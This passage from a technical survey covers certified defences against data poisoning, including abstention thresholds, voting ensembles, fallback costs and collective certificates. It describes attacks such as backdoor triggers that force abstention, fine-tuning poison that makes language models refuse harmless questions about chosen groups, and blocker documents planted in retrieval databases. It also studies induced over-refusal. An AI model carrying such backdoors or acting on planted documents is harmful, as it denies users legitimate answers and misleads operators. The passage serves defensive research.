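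| Errors allowed (b) | Fewest switches for a positive label | Fewest switches for a negative label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 3 | positive, if the true model has fewer than 3 switches |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | positive, if the true model has fewer than 2 switches |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | abstains |

With three errors allowed, a single switch to the right of the target is enough to label it negative, because the three positive examples to the target's left could all be poison. An operator who thinks the true model is simple can still rely on the label at b = 2. This replaces the assumption that a limited class contains the true model with an assumption about the true model's complexity, which may be just as hard to check.

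The original method also has to retrain for every test input. Blum and Saless reduce this computation in some special cases with algorithms that update an earlier solution instead of starting again.

### Abstention caused by sampling

A system may also abstain because it has too few votes to determine reliably which class is ahead. For bagging, Jia and colleagues estimate each class's probability from the votes of 1,000 base classifiers by default, then calculate a lower bound on the leading class's probability and an upper bound on the second's. If the lower bound is not above the upper bound, the system abstains.

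The bounds are wide because they must all hold at once for the whole test set. Jia and colleagues allow a 0.1% total chance of error, which they divide among 10,000 test images and then among ten classes, leaving one in 100 million for each bound. When the votes are split between two classes, the system therefore needs a vote of roughly 590 to 410 before it answers. A DPA ensemble with the same vote would have a certified radius of about 90.

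This makes silencing an input much cheaper than changing its prediction. Take an input on MNIST with a vote of 630 to 370, in an ensemble whose classifiers each train on 30 of the 60,000 examples. If an attacker modifies 100 training examples, about 5% of the samples contain at least one of them. In the worst case, this moves 49 votes and brings the result to 581 to 419, where the system abstains. Reversing the majority would take around 280 modified examples. (Jia and colleagues count each modification once, so in insertions and deletions these numbers double.)

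The operator can reduce this kind of abstention by training more classifiers. With 10,000, a vote of about 5,280 to 4,720 would be enough to avoid abstaining. Jia and colleagues found that certified accuracy rose with the number of classifiers but changed relatively little with the permitted chance of error.

### Base classifiers that abstain

In PECAN, individual base classifiers can abstain too. Zhang and colleagues split the training data into parts as in DPA, but they want protection against backdoor attacks, so they also have to consider a trigger in the test input. For each base classifier, a separate method tries to prove that no trigger of the permitted size could change its vote. If the proof fails, that classifier abstains. The certified radius is

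r = ⌊ (N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t(c′)) / 2 ⌋,

where N₁ and N₂ are the proven votes for the leading class and the runner-up, N₃ is the number of abstentions, and t(c′) is 1 if the runner-up wins ties and 0 otherwise. If the result is negative, there is no certificate at all.

The formula counts every abstaining classifier as a vote for the runner-up, since the attacker might be able to change its vote with a trigger alone. Q has 25 votes for class 3 and 19 for class 5, so its radius is 3 if every vote is proven. If the proof fails for two of the classifiers that vote for class 3, the radius drops to (23 − 19 − 2)/2 = 1. An attacker who poisons one part of the data therefore lowers the radius as much by making a class 3 voter impossible to certify as by making it vote for class 5. Preventing certification may be easier, because the classifier can keep voting for class 3 on the unaltered input.

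Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN and DPA on EMBER, a malware dataset with 600,000 training examples. They poisoned 0.1% of the training set so that malware with a certain trigger would look harmless. They split the data into 3,000 parts, and the systems abstained unless the certificate covered changes to 0.1% of the training set, which is 1,200 insertions and deletions. This threshold was very demanding because the largest possible radius with 3,000 parts is 1,500. A two-way DPA vote would have to be at least 2,700 to 300 to meet it. The table shows how often each system abstained on malware.

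| Features in the trigger | PECAN, no trigger | PECAN, with trigger | DPA, no trigger | DPA, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.25% | 60.58% | 33.66% | 61.75% |
| 2 | 54.50% | 69.16% | 33.70% | 55.27% |
| 3 | 64.91% | 77.43% | 33.45% | 55.54% |

PECAN abstained more often when it protected against larger triggers, even on malware without a trigger. The abstention rate of DPA, which does not check for triggers, stayed at about a third. Adding the trigger raised abstention by 12 to 28 percentage points, although the attack was meant to get malware accepted. All these ensembles were trained on poisoned data, so the figures do not show how many abstentions the poison itself caused.

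With the three-feature trigger, an undefended network accepted 66.37% of the malware as harmless. PECAN accepted only 1.18%, but it abstained on 77.43%. If the fallback let those files through, 78.61% of the malware would get past, more than with no defence. When Zhang and colleagues dropped the proofs and let the ensemble answer every time, it classified 74.53% of the malware correctly, compared with 21.39% for the full system. A plain vote would therefore probably have classified most of the files PECAN abstained on correctly.

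## Experiments on forced abstention and the cost of fallbacks

The attacker in the PECAN tests wanted malware accepted, and the extra abstentions were a side effect. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021), the attacker tried to cause abstentions.

The attack targets test-time certificates, which cover changes to the input, not to the training data. For each image, a certifier program tries to prove that the label stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than ε, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. If the proof fails, the network abstains and a fallback takes over. The attacker wants this to happen on any image that carries a trigger, here a white square of 4 × 4 pixels in the upper left corner. On all other images, the network should remain as accurate and as easy to certify as before, so that the operator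 notices nothing during testing.

The study considers attackers with direct and indirect access. An attacker with direct access trains the network, perhaps as a supplier who sells finished models, and can make failed proofs on triggered images part of the training objective. An attacker with indirect access can only poison the victim's training data, by adding triggered images with random labels. Because these labels contradict each other, the network does not learn the clear preference for one class that the certifier needs on triggered images.

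### How far certification fell

The table shows the share of test images that the certifier could certify, with and without poison equal to 1% of the clean data (600 images on MNIST and about 390 on GTSRB). Adversarial training includes images altered to fool the network, and provable training also optimises the bounds that a certifier computes.

| Dataset and training method | Clean images, no poison | Clean images, poisoned network | Triggered images, no poison | Triggered images, poisoned network |
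|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (ε = 0.02), ordinary | 87.5% | 86.6% | 88.3% | 15.6% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 92.1% | 91.5% | 92.3% | 15.7% |
| MNIST, provable | 97.3% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 33.8% |
| GTSRB (ε = 0.005), ordinary | 46.7% | 38.4% | 47.3% | 13.1% |
| GTSRB, adversarial | 62.5% | 56.4% | 63.1% | 17.5% |
| GTSRB, provable | 83.2% | 82.2% | 83.0% | 40.8% |

Accuracy on clean images hardly changed on MNIST and fell by about one point on GTSRB. The attack was easier to notice on GTSRB, where the certified share of clean images fell by up to eight points, though an operator would need an unpoisoned network for comparison to see the drop. A second certifier gave almost the same results on MNIST.

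Lorenz and colleagues report a largest fall of 95 percentage points with 1% poisoned data, but that figure comes from a direct attack. At ε = 0.05, the certified share of triggered images fell from 94.8% to zero, while the network still labelled 98.6% of them correctly. Poisoning alone lowered the certified share by at most 77 points in the main MNIST tests and 46 on GTSRB. In a separate test with ordinary training on MNIST, the certified share fell from 88.3% to 8.9% with 0.5% poison and to 3.5% with 1%. The main test used the same settings and ended at 15.6%, so results vary noticeably between runs. The published version, *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2023), reports that 1% poison can make the model unavailable for up to 100% of triggered inputs.

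The poisoning attack failed in one setting, but the result was worse for the operator. With provable training at ε = 0.05, the certifier still certified 93.6% of triggered images, but most of the labels were wrong. Averaged over the five values of ε in the experiment, these networks labelled only 8.8% of triggered images correctly, about the same as guessing among ten digits. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that provable training puts so much weight on stable predictions that the network settles on an arbitrary label. An operator who trusted the certificates would have received stable but wrong labels and seldom used the fallback.

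They also tried three existing defences against backdoors. The first removes the neurons that are least active on clean data. Removing 75% of the neurons in one layer raised the certified share of triggered images from 15.6% to 38.0%, still far below the 90.8% for clean images. The other two try to detect a backdoor. One looks for a class that every image can be moved into with unusually small changes, and the other looks for a class whose score jumps. Neither detected this backdoor, because it doesn't favour any class.

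### What the attack means for a voting ensemble

None of these results breaks a certificate. The certifier correctly abstained on triggered images because it could not prove their labels stable, and the networks had no certificate against poisoning. The study shows that forcing abstention is a practical aim for a poisoning attacker, but it does not show how hard this would be against a partition ensemble.

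There, each poisoned example lowers the radius of a given input by at most one, whether or not the input carries a trigger. In the separate MNIST test, 300 poisoned images reduced certification of triggered images to 8.9%. Deep Partition Aggregation with 3,000 parts gives half of the MNIST test images a correct label and a radius of at least 509. If the trigger does not disturb the vote, these inputs keep a radius of at least 209 after 300 poisoned images, and a system with an answer threshold of 200 would still answer. Random labels would also be inefficient against an ensemble, because they spread the lost votes over several classes instead of moving them all to the strongest rival.

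Attackers can force abstention without touching the training data. Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* that small changes to a test input can make a certified network reject it when the network would otherwise have classified it correctly. They call such defences "inherently over-cautious". If the system checks stability within a distance ε, an input is safe from this attack only if its label is stable out to 2ε, because the attacker can move the input by ε and the system then checks a distance ε around the new point. The same factor of two applies to voting systems with an answer threshold.

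### What abstention costs the operator

Lorenz and colleagues describe the cost of a fallback with two formulas, in which a is the abstention rate. If the fallback gives a less accurate answer, the accuracy of the whole system is

u_total = (1 − a) · u_model + a · u_fallback.

If the fallback uses extra resources, the average cost per input is

c_total = c_model + a · c_fallback.

The second formula charges the full cost of the model even when it abstains, because the model runs first on every input.

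Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs a day and an attack raises its abstention rate from 5% to 40%. The prices and accuracies below are also assumptions. The model costs $0.001 per input and is right 95% of the time when it answers. A human review takes three minutes and costs $2. A simpler model costs almost nothing and is right 70% of the time.

| Per day | 5% abstention | 40% abstention |
|---|---|---|
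| Inputs sent to the fallback | 500 | 4,000 |
| Total cost with human review | $1,010 | $8,010 |
| Reviewers' working time | 25 hours | 200 hours |
| Errors with the simpler model as fallback | 625 | 1,500 |

If the reviewers never make mistakes, using them instead of the simpler model costs about $6.67 per error avoided at either abstention rate. In this calculation, the attack multiplies the bill by eight but does not change which fallback is better value.

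Neither formula includes a limit on capacity, which may matter more than the price. A team with 25 hours a day can review the usual 500 cases. During the attack, 3,500 cases a day join a queue, which reaches 17,500 after five days. The team would never clear the backlog without extra staff, because the ordinary cases already fill its day. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback must be able to handle the system's full load. Here that would require staff for 500 hours of review a day, and the model would then save the operator little.

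The formulas also treat both accuracies as fixed. In practice, a system without an attacker abstains mostly on hard inputs, while an attacker can also force it to abstain on easy ones. The simpler model may exceed 70% accuracy on the easy inputs, but the main model would probably have exceeded 95%. The accuracy lost on each input is the difference between the two models' accuracies on that input.

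An attack that relies on a trigger requires the attacker to keep getting the trigger into new inputs. Even if the trigger always works, it must appear in about 37% of all inputs to raise the abstention rate from 5% to 40%. Other people may spread it for the attacker, however. In one scenario that Lorenz and colleagues describe, an app store scans submissions for malware, and the attacker hides the trigger in a software library that many developers use. Their harmless apps then go to manual review as well, which delays everybody's updates. Poisoning that works without a trigger doesn't require this continued effort, although a collective certificate can limit how many inputs it makes the model abstain on at once.

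### What an attacker gains from each fallback

The bill matters to the operator, but an attacker's reasons for forcing an abstention depend on what happens to the input next.

| Fallback | Effect on a silenced input | Who might want this |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the input | It passes without a check | Someone with malware or spam to get through |
| Block the input | A legitimate user or message gets no service | A competitor or a censor |
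| Ask a simpler model | The weaker model decides | Someone who can fool the simpler model |
| Ask a human reviewer | The decision comes later and costs more | Someone who wants delay or an overloaded team |
| Run a slower, more precise certifier | The decision needs more computation | Someone who wants to overload the system |

Accepting the input when the model abstains is the most dangerous fallback for a filter. Forcing an abstention takes less poison than getting a wrong answer past the threshold, and here both let the malicious input through, so the threshold helps the attacker. Blocking the input avoids this problem, but an attacker then needs less poison to suppress legitimate messages. Similarly, an authentication system that refuses access when in doubt keeps impostors out, but an attacker can use the same rule to lock out the real user.

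A simpler fallback model may have learned from the same poisoned data. If so, the combined system is only as well protected as that model on every input where the attacker can force the ensemble to abstain. An operator could instead train the fallback on a small dataset from a trusted source. Human reviewers do not share the ensemble's training data, but a reviewer with eight times the usual workload will probably look less carefully, which may be what an attacker with one bad item to hide wants.

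In a self-driving car, the fallback may have to act within seconds. Lorenz and colleagues give the example of a sticker on a traffic sign that makes the recognition system abstain, so the driver has to take over. The attacker has then switched off the self-driving function for every affected car that passes, without any system misclassifying the sign.

### Defences that look safe because they refuse

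A defence can have the opposite fault and score well against attacks simply because it seldom answers, since an abstention is never a wrong answer. PECAN, for example, accepted almost no malware with a three-feature trigger but abstained on most of it.

One remedy is to report the false-abstention rate, the share of unattacked inputs on which the system abstains when it should have acted. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports this rate alongside the rate of unsafe actions. The paper studies AI agents that make payments using information from several documents, one of which an attacker may have altered. The attack targets the evidence used at the time of the decision, not the training data. The agent reads each document separately, and the system pays only if enough independent sources agree.

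Using five sources, the voting system made no unsafe payments with any of the five language models tested. In 26 episodes without an attack, it abstained once with one model and never with the other four. With so few episodes, even zero abstentions is compatible with a true abstention rate of about 11%. In a separate comparison using one of these models, neither the voting system nor a rival defence that rejects information from untrusted sources made an unsafe payment, so the two would rank equal on unsafe actions alone. However, the voting system paid correctly in 98% of episodes, while the rival made no payments at all.

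A low false-abstention rate does not show how the system behaves under attack. If three sources must all agree, one altered document is enough to make the system abstain. When four of five sources had to agree, the system abstained in at most 6% of cases. Pandey and colleagues therefore define two guarantees. Exact-value tolerance means that the system still produces the right value despite k corrupted sources, which takes at least 2k + 1 independent sources. Safety with abstention means that the system may abstain but never acts on a wrong value, and k + 1 sources are enough. An ensemble with an answer threshold provides safety with abstention for many inputs and exact-value tolerance for fewer.

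One can estimate false abstention for a partition ensemble from published figures. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, an answer threshold of 10 cuts the share of test images that get a correct answer from about 70% to 46.44%. Even without an attack, the system therefore withholds a correct answer on about 24% of all images, or about a third of those it would otherwise classify correctly. It also withholds some wrong answers, but one cannot tell how many from certified accuracy alone.

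*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses test-time certificates to hide private details of an input, by classifying many noisy copies of it and taking a vote. When measuring certified radii, it counts inputs without a reliable winner as abstentions, because leaving them out would overstate the guarantee. On one medical dataset, with 1,000 noisy copies per input, increasing the noise raised abstention from 0.09% to 8.12% and lowered accuracy from 99.84% to 81.95%. With 5,000 copies, abstention at the highest noise level was only 3.63%.

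In another experiment, an attacker tries to reconstruct a typical face for each person in the training data by querying the model repeatedly. Jin and colleagues made the model return a label for every query, so that abstentions could not make the attack fail. The attack's success rate still fell from 73% to 21% at a setting where the model kept 98.4% accuracy. A test of poisoning defences could similarly run each attack with and without the answer threshold.

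### Poisoning that teaches a model to refuse

A language model can also abstain by writing a refusal. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, poisoned the fine-tuning data of language models so that they refused harmless questions about a chosen subject. The poison paired ordinary questions about men, the Democratic Party, gamers or lawyers with polite refusals. The data also included similar questions about other groups with normal answers, which taught the models to react to the group and not the type of question.

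With 1,200 refusals among 10,000 training examples, four open models refused between 87.75% and 90.5% of questions about the target subjects and only about 2% of questions on other subjects. With 2% poison, or 200 examples, one of these models still refused 68% of questions about its target subject. The genuine safety examples, which teach the model to refuse harmful requests, made up 3% of the data. In a medical chatbot, 1% poison created a gap of 23 percentage points in answer rates between the target ethnic group and others. Such a gap could easily go unnoticed in an overall refusal rate if the group is small.

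The attack also worked in federated learning with a single malicious participant, and several methods for detecting unusual contributions failed to stop it. Al Mamun and colleagues argue that refusals are easy to induce because an aligned model can already refuse, so the poison needs to change it only slightly.

In a partition ensemble of language models, the base models can vote for a refusal as they can for any other answer. An attacker who wants the ensemble to refuse must therefore force a particular answer. Ghitu and Wicker's targeted certificate could cover this attack by treating the first token of a refusal as the forbidden output. But refusals can begin with "Sorry", "I apologize" or "I cannot", so the certificate would have to cover all of these openings together.

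The budgets in these experiments are far larger than such certificates can cover. Two hundred poisoned examples would reach nearly all parts of a 50-part ensemble, whose certificates tolerate at most 25 poisoned examples. Each base model would train on about 200 examples, about four of them refusals, the same 2% as before. It is uncertain whether so few refusals are enough, because earlier backdoor attacks became much weaker when an ensemble split the poison among its members.

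A minority of classifiers can make an ensemble with an answer threshold abstain by refusing to vote. If three of the 25 classifiers that vote for class 3 on input Q refused, and the system ignored their votes, the count would be 22 to 19. The radius would fall to 1, below a threshold of 2. Only two classifiers would have to switch to class 5 for the same effect, so refusals are slightly less efficient, but they may be easier to induce.

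### Blocker documents

Retrieval systems are vulnerable to a similar attack that doesn't change the training data. These systems search a database for documents relevant to a question and give them to a language model, which writes the answer. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) added a single document to the database to stop the system from answering one chosen question. They found the document's text by trial and error, without knowing which models the system used.

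Across six small and medium-sized open models and two collections of documents, these blocker documents stopped the system from answering between 28% and 73% of the questions it had answered before. The system retrieved each blocker for its target question more than 97% of the time and never for the other test questions. Models with higher safety scores tended to be easier to block, which Shafran and colleagues attribute partly to the models' reluctance to give unsafe answers. They also note that a refusal is harder to notice than a false answer because it contains nothing to check.

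The blocker works because one model reads all the retrieved documents together. If a system reads each document separately and takes a vote, as Pandey and colleagues do with payment documents, one blocker among five documents controls only one vote. It can still succeed if only one or two of the others contain the answer. A partition ensemble separates training examples in a similar way, but each of its models must learn the whole task from its own part of the data.

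Voting between different language models might also help. A blocker made for one open model blocked at most 19% of questions on another, although Shafran and colleagues expect that an attacker could raise this rate by designing one document against several models. The base classifiers in a partition ensemble usually share an architecture and a training method, so poison may transfer between them more easily. The attacker would still have to poison each part of the training data, whereas a single blocker can reach every model that searches the same database.

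## One attack against many inputs at once

An attacker who wants to flood reviewers with cases, or cause as many errors as possible, must do so with one poisoned training set. Certified accuracy, as Levine and Feizi calculate it, assumes the attacker can choose a different poisoned training set for each input, so one attack's worst possible damage may be well below what the pointwise figures allow. A collective certificate bounds how many predictions in a given set any single attack can change.

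Recent work still relies on pointwise certificates. For example, *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends DPA to graphs by dividing a graph's labels or links among the base classifiers. Its general theorem gives a separate guarantee for each node.

### Two inputs that an attacker cannot flip together

Jia and colleagues give a small example in their work on nearest neighbours, using a classifier in which every training example within a fixed distance of an input votes for its own label. The classifier gets two test inputs right, and an attacker can poison three training examples, which is enough to flip either prediction but not both. Pointwise certification therefore covers neither input, and certified accuracy is 0. Joint certification raises it to 1/2, because at least one of the two predictions must survive the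 attack.

For example, suppose the two inputs have different predicted classes, A for the first and B for the second, and each predicted class leads by five votes but loses ties. The attacker may replace three training examples, which means deleting three and inserting three. To flip the first input's prediction, the attacker inserts three examples of the rival class near it, which cuts the lead to two. Deleting two examples that voted for A then creates a tie, which the rival wins.

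If the inputs are close together and have the same rival, the three inserted examples can count against both winners. Each deletion can count against only one winner, because the deleted example has only one label. Flipping both inputs would take two deletions from class A and two from class B, but the attacker can make only three.

Jia and colleagues turn this argument into a certificate for any group of inputs with different predicted classes, so with ten classes a group can have at most ten members. Random grouping wastes places on inputs that already have their own certificate and on inputs that no group can protect. A better method sets both kinds aside, then builds each group by taking the remaining input with the widest vote gap from each predicted class. On MNIST, with 1,000 poisoned examples, joint certification raised certified accuracy by 15.1%. The argument fails for classifiers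 in which a fixed number of nearest examples vote, because an inserted example then also displaces one that was voting.

### A collective certificate for voting ensembles

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, developed a collective certificate for ensembles of separately trained classifiers. For a partition ensemble, the certificate uses a variable a(i) that is 1 if the attacker poisons the data of base classifier i, and 0 otherwise. The attacker can choose at most b classifiers, where b is the budget, and then controls their votes, as in DPA's proof.

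Take an input with winning class c and a rival c′. A poisoned classifier closes the gap between them by w(i) votes, where w(i) is 2 if it voted for c, 1 if it voted for a third class and 0 if it already voted for c′. The prediction changes if, for at least one rival,

Σ a(i) · w(i) > n(c) − n(c′) − tie(c′),

where tie(c′) is 1 if c′ wins ties against c and 0 otherwise. The certificate is the answer to an optimisation problem: choose the a(i) so that as many inputs as possible meet this condition. If the maximum is 300 out of 10,000 inputs, at least 9,700 predictions survive any attack within the budget. To obtain certified accuracy, one counts only the inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly.

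In a small example, five classifiers choose between two classes for three inputs, and every vote is 3 to 2.

| Input | Classifiers that vote for the winner | Classifiers that vote for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| Y | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 |
| Z | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 5 |

Changing one vote is enough to flip any one of these inputs, so with a budget of 1 the pointwise count certifies none of them. But no classifier votes for the winner on all three. Poisoning classifier 3 flips X and Y, poisoning classifier 1 flips X and Z, and no single classifier can be used to flip all three. The collective certificate therefore guarantees one prediction out of three. With a budget of 2, the attacker can flip all three inputs by poisoning classifiers 1 and 3, so the collective certificate guarantees none of them either.

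The result is exact under the worst-case assumption, but that assumption gives the attacker more power here than in a pointwise certificate. It grants the attacker control of a classifier's vote on every input in the set, not just one, through a single poisoned example. Real attacks may therefore fall further short of a collective bound than of a pointwise one.

### Splitting the test set

With 50 classifiers and a budget of 12, an attacker can choose from about 121 billion sets of classifiers. Chen and colleagues classify the problem as NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They argue that it can be written as a binary integer linear program, a type of problem known to be hard. This does not prove that the problem is NP-hard, because easy problems can also be written this way, but the conclusion is correct.

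An example based on a social network shows why. Each person has one classifier, and each pair of friends has one test input. On that input, the two friends' classifiers vote for the rival and all the others vote for the winner. If the budget is just large enough to change a prediction, the attacker must leave both friends' classifiers alone to change it. The best attack therefore spares the group of people, of a fixed size, with the most friendships among its members. Finding that group is known to be NP-hard.

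Chen and colleagues get around this by splitting the test set into small groups, solving the problem for each group separately, and adding up the maximum numbers of changed predictions. The total is an upper bound because a single attack on the whole test set cannot change more predictions in any group than the best attack on that group alone. It may be too high, since the best attacks on two groups may require different poison. Groups of one input give the pointwise count, and larger groups give tighter bounds but take much longer to solve. For a fixed group size, computing time grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

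### Hash bagging and its results

In ordinary bagging, the same example may appear in several of the random samples, so a few well-chosen examples can reach more than half of the classifiers. On CIFAR-10 with 50 classifiers, Chen and colleagues could not certify any of such an ensemble's predictions at a budget of 10% of the number of classifiers, even collectively.

Their alternative, hash bagging, uses a hash function to assign the examples. If the samples together are as large as the dataset, this is the same as DPA's partition. To train more classifiers, the operator divides the data again with another hash function, so each inserted or deleted example reaches at most one classifier per division. The additional classifiers helped little. On Bank, a dataset about telephone marketing, 40 overlapping classifiers certified about as much as 20 separate ones, because each poisoned example could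 change two votes out of 40 instead of one out of 20.

The table shows how many of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images have a certified correct prediction with 50 classifiers and hash bagging.

| Budget as a share of the number of classifiers | Pointwise | Collective, whole test set | Collective, split test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,305 | 6,410 | 6,490 |
| 10% | 5,864 | 5,985 | 6,147 |
| 15% | 5,186 | 5,342 | 5,553 |
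| 20% | 4,705 | 4,848 | 5,113 |
| 25% | 3,884 | 4,006 | 4,341 |

At the largest budget, about 12 insertions or deletions, the collective certificate with splitting covers 457 more images than the pointwise count. Both use the same classifiers and votes, so the whole improvement comes from not letting the attacker choose a new set of changes for each image.

Splitting the test set into small groups gives the best results here, although in principle it can only weaken the bound. This is because Chen and colleagues limited computing time to two seconds per input, which was enough for the solver to finish on the small groups but not on the whole test set. A solver that runs out of time can still give a valid upper limit on the number of changed predictions, but this limit may be far above the true maximum.

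### Why the advantage shrinks at larger budgets

On Bank, with 20 classifiers, the pointwise count implies that an attacker with a budget of 1 could change up to 401 of 10,000 predictions. The collective certificate lowers this limit to 282, a reduction of 29.7%. With a budget of 5, it lowers the limit from 5,314 to 5,070, a reduction of only 4.59%. Chen and colleagues could solve these problems exactly within about 100 seconds, so a lack of computing time does not explain the smaller reduction. The percentage fell because the number of exposed predictions grew much faster than the number saved, which roughly doubled from 119 to 244.

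Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to the number of possible attacks. There are 20 ways to poison one classifier out of 20, but 15,504 ways to poison five. With so many options, at least one probably changes most of the exposed predictions at once.

It also matters how far each input's radius lies below the budget. Input Q from the 50-classifier example has 25 votes for class 3 and 19 for class 5. With a budget of 9, about 92% of the possible choices of nine classifiers would flip Q, so the attacker hardly needs to consider it when planning an attack. An input with 31 votes for class 3 and 14 for class 5 has a radius of 8, and the attacker can flip it only if all nine poisoned classifiers are among the 31 that vote for class 3. Fewer than 1% of the choices meet this condition.

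A collective certificate mostly helps inputs whose radius is just below the budget, like the second one, because the attacker must choose which of them to attack. As the budget grows, more of the exposed inputs are like Q.

The decline was smaller on Electricity, a dataset about electricity prices, where few votes were close. The reduction fell from 40.1% at a budget of 1 to 27.3% at a budget of 4. At that budget, only 539 of 10,000 predictions lacked a pointwise certificate.

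### Collective certificates that use the effect of each change

LabelCert, the exact method for label flips in very wide networks, also has a collective version, which looks for the one set of flipped labels that changes the most test predictions. In the earlier two-class test on Cora-ML, four flips could change any one prediction, but Sabanayagam and colleagues found that no set of four could change them all. For each of the graph networks in their main comparison, more than 40% of the predictions did not change under the worst attack.

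The two certificates can also rank models differently. With two flips, APPNP was the most robust architecture by the pointwise measure, but SGC, a simpler architecture, was the most robust by the collective measure. An operator worried about total errors might therefore choose a different model than an operator worried about a single target.

In the collective results, going from one flip to two lowered the share of surviving predictions by more than 25 points for both SGC and APPNP, but going from four to five lowered it by only 0.8 points. Similar plateaus appeared on other datasets, and Sabanayagam and colleagues do not know the cause. One possible explanation is that flipping a label from the first class to the second makes predictions of the first class easier to change and predictions of the second class harder to change. One attack would then have trouble changing both kinds. A vote-counting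 certificate cannot account for such conflicts, because it counts every poisoned classifier as voting the way the attacker wants on every input.

Exact certificates can also reveal that one change does a lot of damage. On a small social network of karate club members, flipping a single label reduced one graph neural network's accuracy by 50%. Certifying many inputs together is even harder to scale than certifying one, because every test input adds another yes-or-no variable. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore used random sets of 50 test nodes on the real-world graphs.

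*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applies the collective approach to few-shot classifiers, which learn a new task from a handful of examples with the help of a large pretrained model. The main tests use five classes with ten examples each, and an attacker can alter up to T of these 50 examples. An altered example counts as one change here, not two. The classifier compares an input with the examples of each class and with a text description of the class. It discards the largest and smallest distances within a class before averaging the rest, which limits the influence of poisoned examples.

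The certificate depends on how the attacker divides the altered examples among the classes. The pointwise version allows a different division for every test input, while the collective version, LeFCert-C, requires one division for all of them. There are only 126 ways to distribute up to four altered examples among five classes, so the algorithm tries them all and keeps the one that leaves the most inputs uncertified. This took about six seconds. The table shows certified accuracy at T = 4 on two image datasets and two citation networks.

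| Dataset | Pointwise | Collective |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 90% | 94% |
| Tiered-ImageNet | 71% | 85% |
| Cora | 24% | 41% |
| CiteSeer | 15% | 31% |

Here the advantage did not shrink as the budget grew. On Tiered-ImageNet it rose from one point at T = 1 to 14 points at T = 4. An attacker who uses more of the budget on one class has less left for the others, and there are few ways to divide it, so attacking inputs from one class still limits attacks on inputs from other classes. At T = 5, both certificates dropped to zero on all four datasets because five altered examples are half of a class, more than the classifier can discard from either end.

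The collective certificates in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* cover batches of 100 prompts, using ensembles of 20 language models. The gains against any change in the first token resemble those of Chen and colleagues. For Gemma2-2B, the certified share rose from 45.2% to 54.4% at a budget of 5 but did not rise at a budget of 9.

The reported gains are much larger when the attacker is trying to produce a specified unsafe token. The certified share for the same model rose from 26.2% to 95.5% at a budget of 9. This result needs checking because, in the optimisation problem as printed, the attacker can influence only models that already vote for the unsafe token, when an attack needs to influence models that don't. If the experiments used the same condition, the figures overstate the protection.

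### No extra protection for a single target

A collective certificate guarantees how many predictions will stay the same, but not which ones. In the five-classifier example with a budget of 1, one of X, Y and Z is sure to keep its prediction, but an attacker can still flip whichever of them they prefer. If the set contains only one input, the collective certificate of Chen and colleagues is the same as the pointwise one. A company that wants one advertisement to pass a spam filter is unaffected if the same poison fails on 4,000 other messages.

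The bound does help against attackers who need many successes. Suppose a spammer has 40 drafts, none of them with a pointwise certificate, and a collective certificate for these drafts limits the number of changed predictions to 25. A spammer who needs 30 drafts to get through will fail, while one who needs a single draft may still succeed. But the certificate has to cover the drafts themselves, because an attacker can direct the poison at them. A limit of 25% for a whole test set therefore does not guarantee that at most ten of the 40 get through.

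The operator therefore has to decide which inputs to count together. Chen and colleagues suggest using all the inputs that a model classifies at once or, if inputs arrive one at a time, all the predictions it has made so far. The result applies to those inputs and one trained model. If the operator retrains on newly collected data, an attacker may be able to poison the new data differently and change other predictions.

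### Limiting forced abstentions

The same optimisation problem could bound how many inputs an attacker can force a system to abstain on at once, if the system abstains whenever an input's radius is below a threshold t. It would count the inputs whose radius falls below t instead of the predictions that change. This is a proposal, as none of the collective certificates described above counts abstentions.

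For a partition ensemble, only the condition for counting an input changes. An input that the system answers on clean data no longer gets its original answer if, for at least one rival,

Σ a(i) · w(i) > n(c) − n(c′) − tie(c′) − 2t.

With t = 0, this is the earlier condition for a changed prediction. With t = 2, the right-hand side for Q is 6 − 0 − 4 = 2. Poisoning two classifiers that voted for class 3 closes the gap by 4, which is enough, but poisoning one closes it by only 2. This matches the earlier result that silencing Q takes two poisoned examples.

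The count also includes inputs on which the attacker makes a wrong answer pass the threshold, so the maximum bounds the total number of abstentions and wrong answers. The count would exclude inputs on which the system abstains without any attack. Splitting the test set would work as before.

Such a limit would help an operator plan a fallback. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, with the answer threshold and the budget both at 10, the pointwise figures leave about 2,700 of the 10,000 test images correctly answered but open to forced abstention. An operator who relies on those figures would need reviewers for all 2,700 on top of the usual cases. A collective bound might show that one poisoned training set can force abstention on considerably fewer.

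The saving would probably follow the same pattern as for changed predictions, since the threshold has the same effect as reducing every vote gap by 2t. Images with a clean radius of 19 would benefit most, because forcing an abstention on one of them takes the attacker's entire budget. Images with a radius of 10 would benefit least, because almost any attack could force an abstention by moving a single vote from the winner to its strongest rival.

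## Whether certified accuracy is the right summary

Papers on poisoning certificates usually summarise a defence by its certified accuracy at a given budget. There are three arguments for this. The figure is sound, because no attack within the budget can change a prediction that counts towards it. It allows a fair comparison of defences, because it does not depend on which attacks a researcher tried. And if an attacker's targets are drawn at random from the same source as the test set, it equals the share of targets that the defence is guaranteed to get right.

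### Soundness

The first premise still holds when the attacker chooses its target. Every prediction counted in certified accuracy stays correct under every attack within the budget, so certified accuracy is also a lower bound on the system's test accuracy under any single such attack.

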